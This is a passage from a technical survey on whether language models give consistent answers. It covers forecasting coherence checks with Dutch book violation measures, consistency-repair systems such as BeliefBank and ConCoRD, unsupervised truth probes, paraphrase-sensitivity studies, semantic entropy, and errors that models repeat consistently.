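| GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question first | 3% | 17% | not tested | 69% |

Random variation explains little of this. Asking the same question four times without rewording it produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it.

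The last row shows GPT-4's results when Fluri and colleagues prompted it to be consistent under negation. It nearly stopped failing that check, but did slightly worse on paraphrases and no better on Bayes' rule. They take this as weak evidence that a model can become more consistent in one respect without becoming more consistent in general.

GPT-4's 59% on Bayes' rule and 11% on negation are not comparable, because the Bayes' rule check counts much smaller gaps as strong. Its score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over four percentage points is enough. In the negation check, the gap has to exceed twenty points.

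### Ten rules for forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) set out to measure all such violations in one unit. They used ten checks, including these six, where F is the probability the model gives.

| Check | What the model forecasts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P in two wordings | the forecasts are equal |
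| Consequence | P; Q, which follows from P | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And-or | P; Q; both; at least one | F(P) + F(Q) = F(both) + F(at least one) |
| Conditional | P; Q if P happens; both | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(both) |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P if Q happens; P if Q does not | F(P) is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of Q and not Q |

For the and-or rule, suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday and 40% on both days. To be consistent, it must estimate a 70% chance of rain on at least one of the days. The remaining four checks are variants, such as a chain of two conditionals.

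### What a contradiction costs in bets

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its negation a 55% chance. Treat each forecast as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast comes true. A trader who sells both tickets at these prices collects $1.15 and pays out $1 on exactly one of them, keeping 15 cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them.

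If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the bet and make unlimited money from any inconsistency, however small. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a negation pair, it has a formula:

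violation = −2 ln( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) )

For prices of 60% and 55%, this is −2 ln(√0.27 + √0.22), or about 0.023. The trader reaches this value by moving the two prices to 52.6% and 47.4%, which add up to 100%.

| Trade | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Event, from 60% to 52.6% | −0.132 | +0.171 |
| Negation, from 55% to 47.4% | +0.155 | −0.148 |
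| Both | +0.023 | +0.023 |

The trader makes the same profit in both columns, so the trader takes no risk. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give a profit of about 0.057.

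A 60% forecast can't be marked right or wrong even after the event has happened, so wrong answers can't be counted and the error floor doesn't apply. The trader's profit is used instead. It is the amount by which the trader's prices score better than the model's forecasts on the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, in every possible outcome. This guarantee covers the set of questions as a whole. If the event in the example happens, the adjusted forecast of 52.6% for the event scores worse than the original 60%, but the gain on the negated question makes up for the loss.

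### Writing and checking the questions

The tests depend on correct logical links between the questions. Paleka and colleagues collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had language models generate 2,621 more from news articles. Events in the news have mostly happened, so questions drawn directly from articles would too often have the answer "yes". To correct this, a model produced variants with a different company or place, such as Ford instead of Tesla. A system with web access then supplied the outcomes. In a test on the questions from the forecasting sites, its error rate was below 5%.

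GPT-4o wrote the negated and combined questions. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant two questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated pairs for each check. A model then rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. Its instructions include an example that a human tester could easily get wrong: "At least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050", because nobody knows what the world's population will be. Since models did most of this checking, some of the violations may be false alarms.

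### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Once the events had resolved, Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. They excluded forecasters that scored worse than that. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to forecast worse. The last column gives the failure rate of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

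| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Tests o1-mini failed, forecasting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The conditional check correlates well with accuracy on both sets of questions, while the negation check's correlation has opposite signs on the two sets. One reason may be that a bad forecaster can easily pass some of the checks. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation, paraphrase and and-or. It fails the conditional rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%, as well as the chain of conditionals and a rule about "P, or else Q without P". Of the ten rules, these three had the highest correlations with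 the Brier score on the news questions.

The comparison covers at most 15 forecasters, many of them versions of the same model, and better models tend to do better on most tests. Still, the combined consistency score tracked forecasting accuracy somewhat better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The correlations for consistency compare whole forecasters, so they could help a developer choose between models, but they don't show that a forecast involved in a contradiction is worse than the same model's other forecasts.

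A later experiment found a similar pattern with newer models and a different measure. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. Their trader faces fixed prices but can stake only $1 in total. One model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. Spreading the dollar evenly over the three tickets guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. Across the models, the rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

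The average profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Not all tests find large violations. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports excellent scores for most models on two checks: whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, and whether an outcome that implies another gets the lower probability. Both checks compare outcomes of the same event, so a model given the whole list can make the numbers add up. It cannot do this when related questions are asked in separate conversations.

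### Making forecasts consistent

If consistent models forecast better, making a model consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. For each question, their program generated a related one, got the model's forecasts for both, computed the trader's prices and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. They could repeat this on the adjusted forecasts to get closer to consistency.

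Four rounds of adjustment for negation cut the failure rate on that check from 43% to 9% but worsened the Brier score on the news questions from 0.185 to 0.201. The model also failed some other checks more often. Adjustment for paraphrase cut failures from 27% to 3% and improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. Adjustment for expected evidence improved the score to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy.

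The difference between negation and paraphrase may come from the averaging. The adjustment converts two forecasts for the same event to log-odds and averages them. This cancels some of the noise if the forecasts are about equally good, but if the model handles negated questions worse, it brings the extra errors into the original forecast. The rule provides no way to tell which of two conflicting forecasts deserves more weight.

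In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the model's reasoning. They had a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news answer a question and a cluster of related ones, then compared several ways of reconciling the answers. Negative numbers in the table are improvements over the unadjusted forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% |
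|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than asking ten times and averaging the answers, which uses no logical rules. The trained model had the best accuracy, but its improvement shrank to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning. Its training also needed an answer key, because it learned from questions with known outcomes.

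Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on forecast outcomes reduced violations on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target consistency.

### Repairing a set of answers

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of repair to factual questions. It gives a question-answering model an external memory of its own answers and a list of logical rules that link them. A constraint solver looks for the set of answers that best matches both the rules and the model's confidence, and flips any stored answers that conflict with it. The system can also show the model relevant earlier answers when asking a new question. In a controlled test with facts about animals and plants, the answers became more consistent and more accurate.

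BeliefBank needs people to write its rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which replaces those rules with a second model that judges whether two answers support or contradict each other. That makes ConCoRD easier to use on new topics, but the second model can be wrong. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) classes both systems as enforcing consistency when a model answers rather than during training.

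In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 90%, 95% and 60%, respectively. Flipping the third answer gives a combined weight of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.342, compared with 0.057 for flipping the first and 0.027 for flipping the second. The solver therefore flips the third, giving the correct answer that a sparrow has feet.

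The same procedure can introduce errors. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, 60% confident that the capital is inland and 95% confident that Sydney is not inland. These answers cannot all be true, so the procedure flips the second because the model is least confident in it. The answers are now consistent, but two are wrong instead of one, since the capital is Canberra, which is inland. The procedure improves accuracy only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in the right ones that conflict with them.

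### Looking for truth inside the model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applies the negation rule to a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A model may represent a fact correctly but output something else, for example because it reproduces a common mistake from its training text. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, is designed to find the representation without labelled examples.

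1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no".
2. Let the model read both, and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average of the "yes" group from each "yes" activation, and do the same for the "no" group. Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the groups would be the word "yes" or "no" itself.
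4. Train a probe, a simple function that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to make the following quantity as small as possible.

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probe's values for the two statements. The first part is zero if they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. The second part rules out giving every statement 0.5, which would also make the first part zero. The whole expression is zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other 0.

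Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But the training objective doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the objective's value unchanged, just as reversing the answer key leaves every negation pair consistent, so someone has to work out which end means "true" in another way.

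Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a broader objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They proved that a probe can satisfy the objective perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement 1 and the "no" statement 0 when the question mentions a coastal city, and the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair would add up to 1 and no value would be near 0.5, but the probe would show only whether the question mentions a coastal city, not which statement is true.

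They also showed that this can happen in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, the probe could detect the word and miss the answer to the question. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could track what Alice thought. The second failure is more worrying, because representing what people believe, as well as what is true, helps a model process human writing.

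The method can still be useful despite the proof, because the proof allows probes of any complexity, while Burns and colleagues used linear ones, which can only detect properties that the model represents in a simple way. The experiments show that truth is not always the most prominent of these properties. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average separately. This removes many prominent but irrelevant differences, and it made probes much better at ignoring planted distractions. They acknowledge that it does not separate what a model knows from what it simulates, such as the beliefs of a character in the text.

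## Correlation studies: whether sensitivity to wording and format predicts wrong answers

Models that make more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, but that result compares models with each other. To catch individual errors, a developer needs to know whether a model is more often wrong on the questions where its answer changes with wording or format. Most studies of rewording instead measure how much a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark changes. Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself identify which answers to distrust.

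### How much accuracy changes with the wording

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two small models on about 300 questions from each half of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. Each model also answered one paraphrase of every question, written by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. The largest drop was from 84% to 74%, for Mistral-7B on the easier half. Some paraphrases added or lost information, so sensitivity to wording does not explain the whole drop.

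Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a much larger test of 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, with five paraphrases of each. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions drew more than one answer from the same model, depending on the benchmark. This share grew with every paraphrase added, so the figure applies to six wordings (the original and five paraphrases) and would be higher with twenty. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking barely changed.

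Multiple-choice questions limit how much an answer can vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer freely on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of correct answers to the original wording on the left and the average over all wordings on the right.

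| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 76.3 → 73.7 | 94.0 → 89.7 | 94.4 → 90.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 → 15.2 | 70.6 → 68.2 | 94.9 → 89.6 | 95.9 → 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 17.4 | 56.6 → 55.8 | 94.0 → 89.2 | 79.2 → 78.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 → 3.1 | 28.8 → 29.6 | 77.8 → 71.4 | 30.0 → 26.6 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 → 0.9 | 16.9 → 18.3 | 83.1 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 73.5 |
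| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 → 4.0 | 65.2 → 61.3 | 94.2 → 88.9 | 92.5 → 87.7 |

Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and a majority vote over all wordings also got 16.9% right. But when Faghih and colleagues labelled every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, the vote and the original answer had different labels on 23% of the 385 questions. About 22 questions changed from right to not right, and about 22 changed the other way. On the other 45 or so, one answer was incorrect and the other was not attempted.

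GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, 25% in every wording, and 49% in at least one. Faghih and colleagues treat the 49% as an estimate of what the model has learned but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a free-form answer is rarely right by luck. This argument is less convincing when a question has only a few plausible answers, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

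Part of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K probably comes from bad paraphrases. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for every model. GPT-4.1 lost more than GPT-3.5, although GPT-4.1's majority answers were almost as accurate as its original ones. A paraphrase that omits a number from a mathematics problem would lower any model's accuracy. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they judged, a higher rate than on any other benchmark.

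Faghih and colleagues then required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase as well. The share of questions on which the majority vote and the original answer had different labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. The stricter filter also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, which could explain some of the decrease. Still, bad paraphrases seem to account for much of the instability measured in accurate models.

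### Order, format and layout

A tester can also change a prompt's layout, the order of the options or the method for extracting the model's answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, which measures how much accuracy varies across prompt formats with the same meaning, such as those that differ only in spacing or separators. Faghih and colleagues report that trivial changes of this kind moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

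In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked ten models questions like "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and then repeated each question with the names swapped. The order of the names influenced the models' choices more than the other shortcuts the researchers measured, such as a preference for the more famous item. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Swapping the names is an unusually safe metamorphic relation because it needs no paraphraser and cannot change which river is longer.

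The scoring method matters as well. Some benchmarks calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and count the most probable one as its answer, so a right option can lose because it is awkwardly worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes ParaEval, which paraphrases the options and scores each by its most probable wording. This raised the scores of right and wrong options by nearly the same amount, but the small differences were enough to change accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on easy ARC questions in English, where the wrong options gained slightly more, and rose by 4.0 points on harder ones in Spanish, where the right options gained slightly more.

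### Separating wording from chance

Cho and colleagues showed that some answers change even when a tester repeats the same input. Faghih and colleagues did not measure this noise but tried to remove it by having the models always pick the most probable next word, as did Lunardi and colleagues and Navarro Carranza.

Turning off random sampling makes the experiment repeatable, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 51% and "Sydney" 49%, and a paraphrase reverses the numbers. With sampling off, the model always answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to the other, so the wording appears to determine the answer. With sampling on, it gives each answer about half the time under both wordings, and answers to the two paraphrases disagree about as often as repeated answers to the same wording.

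*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often language models that grade text give the same grade when a prompt is repeated and when it is reworded. Agreement was lower after rewording than after repetition on every task. For grading coherence, the agreement score was 0.18 lower on average across 19 models. Noisy grading made the measured effect of wording smaller, because a model that already disagrees with itself on identical prompts has less agreement to lose. A study that leaves random sampling on and finds little extra disagreement after rewording may therefore have missed real sensitivity to wording.

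Researchers also need a control when they test something other than wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether targeted changes to prompts alter a model's answers. In 14 cases the answers differed significantly from repeated answers to the original prompt. In 12 of these, the effect was no longer significant when compared with that of an ordinary paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the difference. But a researcher who compares only with repeated sampling may attribute to the particular change an effect that any rewording would have.

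### Do models waver on the questions they get wrong?

In an early study, *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that predictions sensitive to changes in the prompt were less often right. Each prompt contained an instruction, a few solved examples and a text to classify. For each text, they reworded the instruction or reordered the examples, and defined sensitivity as the share of altered prompts that changed the model's label. Across ten datasets, the average correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was between −0.28 and −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of change.

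A correlation of −0.40 is useful but weak, since it accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Across datasets, it ranged from −0.82 to 0.04. The two models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, are small by current standards. When researchers swapped one human-written instruction for another, GPT-J changed its label 43% of the time, but some of the instructions were not exact paraphrases. For example, one asked whether a product review was positive, and another asked whether the reviewer would recommend the product.

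Chen and colleagues had to correct for label bias before measuring sensitivity. A model that gives one label a high probability whatever the text says looks stable, because rewording doesn't change its answer. After the correction, average sensitivity roughly doubled. The same problem probably explains an odd result from Lunardi and colleagues. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 among their larger models but −0.51 among the smaller ones. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as one would expect if they always picked the same option. Such a model is perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. These correlations, too, compare whole models.

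Faghih and colleagues publish figures that can be used to test, question by question, whether instability predicts wrong answers. They count a question as unstable if a model's answers to its different wordings received at least two different labels. They report the share of unstable questions separately for questions the model got right in the original wording and for the rest. A simple detector that trusts stable questions and distrusts unstable ones has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between these two shares. One can also calculate how accurate the model would be if it answered only the stable questions.

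| Model and benchmark | Unstable among right answers | Unstable among the rest | AUROC | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on stable questions | Share of questions that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 14% | 50% | 0.68 | 82% | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 23% | 54% | 0.66 | 76% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 55% | 49% | 0.47 | 29% | 26% | 49% |
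| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 34% | 42% | 0.54 | 38% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 60% | 41% | 0.40 | 20% | 14% | 55% |

The detector helps on TruthfulQA with a strong model. On SimpleQA, it barely helps with GPT-4.1 and does worse than a random order with GPT-4o. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the original SimpleQA questions. A model that declines one wording will often decline the others, so GPT-4o never tried to answer many of the questions where its responses were stable.

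These AUROCs probably understate how well a detector that compares the answers themselves would do. If a model answers "Sydney" to one wording and "Melbourne" to another, both answers are labeled "incorrect" and the question counts as stable, but comparing the answers would flag it. Questions that the model gets right in every wording would still count as stable, so comparing answers could only raise the share of flagged questions among the rest. The figures are also rough. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, they imply that 39% of the questions are unstable, while another table in the same paper gives 30%.

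Comparing a model's choice with its other answers may work better. Lehmann and colleagues asked models separately for the numbers behind a comparison, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and checked whether the direct choice between the two items matched those numbers. The choice was usually right when it matched, even if shortcuts such as fame favored the other item, and often wrong when it followed the shortcuts and contradicted the numbers.

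### Questions about pictures

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about images. They reworded each question, translated it into 11 other languages, and altered the image in 27 small ways, such as shifting it by a few pixels. In one case, a model correctly said that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, then said "no" after the picture moved by two pixels. Models were consistently much more likely to be right on questions they answered the same way throughout.

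The number of questions a detector would flag depends heavily on the kind of alteration. GPT-4o changed its answer on 93% of the images after at least one alteration, but most of this came from red text written across the image, such as an instruction to answer "No". Shifting the image sideways changed its answer on only 19%. A detector that included the red text would flag almost every question, so its flags would hardly help identify wrong answers.

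A detector can use rephrased questions that aren't exact paraphrases, as long as they have the same correct answer as the original. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), which uses rephrased questions to decide when a model should answer questions about images, points out that its "rephrasings" are often not true paraphrases. For example, a detector could pair "Which city is Australia's capital?" with "In which city does the Australian parliament sit?", which has a different meaning but the same answer.

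### Token probability and semantic entropy

The obvious alternative to rewording is to use the probability a model gives its own answer, usually called token probability because models produce text in short pieces called tokens. Chen and colleagues compared the two as a basis for abstention, which means declining to answer when a score is too low. They let the model answer a growing share of the questions, called coverage, starting with those with the best scores, and used F1 to measure the quality of the answers at each level of coverage. They summarised the results as the area under the curve of F1 against coverage.

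With human-written instructions, sensitivity beat token probability by an average of 4.1 points for GPT-J and 5.0 for GPT-Neo. With reordered examples, the margins were 3.0 and 1.4 points. These points are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above because they measure something else. Token probability worked better on tasks where the models were less sensitive, and sensitivity worked better where they were more sensitive, so a developer with access to both could combine them. Sensitivity needs only the model's answers, so it can be used even when a company sells access to a model without revealing its probabilities. Rabinovich and colleagues (2023) combined a model's consistency across paraphrases of factual questions with other measurements to predict whether it would answer correctly.

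Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning across repeated samples from a single wording of the question.

1. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling turned on.
2. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The score is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero if all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

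Suppose ten samples include "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. Counting each phrase as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.09, which suggests the model is very unsure. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of zero, because all ten mean Canberra. If eight meant Canberra and two meant Sydney, it would be 0.50. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the same formula, but calculate the shares from answers to altered versions of the question and image.

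Semantic entropy and sensitivity to wording can give different results. If a model answers "Canberra" with near certainty to one wording and "Sydney" with near certainty to another, resampling either wording gives an entropy of about zero, and the conflict appears only when the two wordings are compared. Resampling, unlike paraphrasing, cannot change the meaning of the question. Neither method catches an error that the model repeats across samples and wordings.

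### Turning five paraphrases into a decision

In this invented example, a developer wants a model to answer only when it is probably right. She takes 200 questions with known answers, has the model answer five wordings of each, and counts, for each question, how many of the five answers match the most common one.

| Matching answers out of five | Questions | Most common answer right | Share right |
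|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 4 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 2 or fewer | 30 | 9 | 30% |

If the model answered everything, it would be right on 142 of the 200 questions, or 71%. If it answered only when all five matched, it would answer half the questions and be right on 90% of those. If it answered when at least four matched, it would answer 70% of the questions and be right on 84% of those. The number of matches predicts whether the model is right with an AUROC of 0.79.

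The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and an abstention scores 0, answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). When c is 4, the chance has to be above 80%, so the model should answer only when all five answers match. When c is 1, it has to be above 50%, and four matching answers are enough.

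The developer now asks for the capital of Australia in five wordings and gets "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once. With c = 4 the model abstains, although its most common answer is right. With c = 1 it answers "Canberra".

The 70% in the table comes from only 40 questions, so the true share could easily be 14 points higher or lower. As with any threshold on agreement, the developer also has to assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

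Paraphrases can also change how often a model answers without making its answers more reliable. Faghih and colleagues asked models to write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with the paraphrases in context. On SimpleQA, this led GPT-3.5 to decline far fewer questions, so its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%.

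### Difficulty and the shrinking signal

Chen and colleagues warn that they found a correlation and did not test for a cause. A difficult question can make a model's answers both unstable and wrong, without either causing the other. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the stability of small open models could predict which questions much larger commercial models would get right. The small models' stability cannot measure the large models' uncertainty, so it must partly measure the difficulty of the question. A detector can use stability to predict errors even if it only reflects difficulty. But to learn whether rewording adds information beyond difficulty, a developer should compare it with another measure of difficulty, such as the share of other models that get the question wrong.

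If difficulty causes both sensitivity to wording and wrong answers, making a model more stable need not make it more accurate. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. After further training for consistency, its answer changed with the wording on 7 of 158 questions, down from 23. The number of correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking for changed answers could therefore have revealed at most 23 of the 25 errors before the training and 7 of the 28 afterwards.

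Larger models are also more stable. On GSM8K, the majority vote and the original answer had different labels on 17.7% of questions for Qwen-3 0.6B and 4.1% for Qwen-3 32B, or 3.1% when the larger model reasoned before answering. As real errors become rarer, faulty paraphrases cause a larger share of the alarms. With reasoning, Qwen-3 32B correctly answered all 141 MATH-500 questions counted for it in their original wording, but about six were still unstable. These were false alarms for a detector meant to find errors in the original answers.

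## Sampling experiments: wrong answers that a model repeats

Checks that look for changed answers cannot find an error that stays the same, and most of the chest X-ray model's errors after its consistency training were of this kind. To measure how common such errors are, researchers use questions with known answers, ask a model each question many times, and count the wrong answers that don't vary.

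### Counting self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a strict definition.

1. The model answers a question with random sampling turned off. This is called its greedy answer.
2. A grading model, Llama 3.1 70B, compares the greedy answer with the answer key.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model answers the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5.
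4. A program checks whether the answers mean the same thing, using the test from semantic entropy.
5. If all 15 samples match the greedy answer, the error is self-consistent. If even one differs, it is inconsistent.

This definition leaves out many errors that voting cannot correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row, so more than half of such errors would count as inconsistent.

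Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine open-weight models, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As a made-up example, suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each. The large model makes half as many errors in total, but resampling cannot reveal 50% of them, compared with 25% for the small model.

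Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will repeat it every time, and the experiment will count that answer as a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the grader's verdicts by hand and disagreed with only one, but that check did not test the keys.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three versions of each alteration. They scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 is a common threshold for accepting an answer without review.

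| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with consistency of at least 0.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 (investment analysis exam) | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT (market analysis exam) | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (calculations from financial tables) | 327 | 271 | 83% |
| All | 2,014 | 1,213 | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 only reduced the share of all answers that were wrong but passed from 5.24% to 5.05%. The share is highest on FinQA, even though a model can write any number there, so wrong answers might be expected to vary. The model may misread a table the same way each time, or the answer key may be wrong.

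The 2,014 wrong answers come from many altered forms of 800 questions, so the same error can be counted many times. The figures also include negated questions. On these, a model that repeats its answer looks consistent on this scale, but a negation check would flag it.

### Detectors on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues then tested whether other detectors could find the errors that sampling misses. They measured how well each detector separated right answers from inconsistent errors and, separately, from self-consistent errors. The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over four models and two question sets.

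| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the samples of a self-consistent error agree by definition, while some right answers vary and get a higher score. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors don't use repeated samples. A self-consistent error also tends to have a high token probability, and the model often confirms it when asked whether it is correct. Probes did best, but the probes tested need labelled answers for training.

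### When voting does worse than one sample

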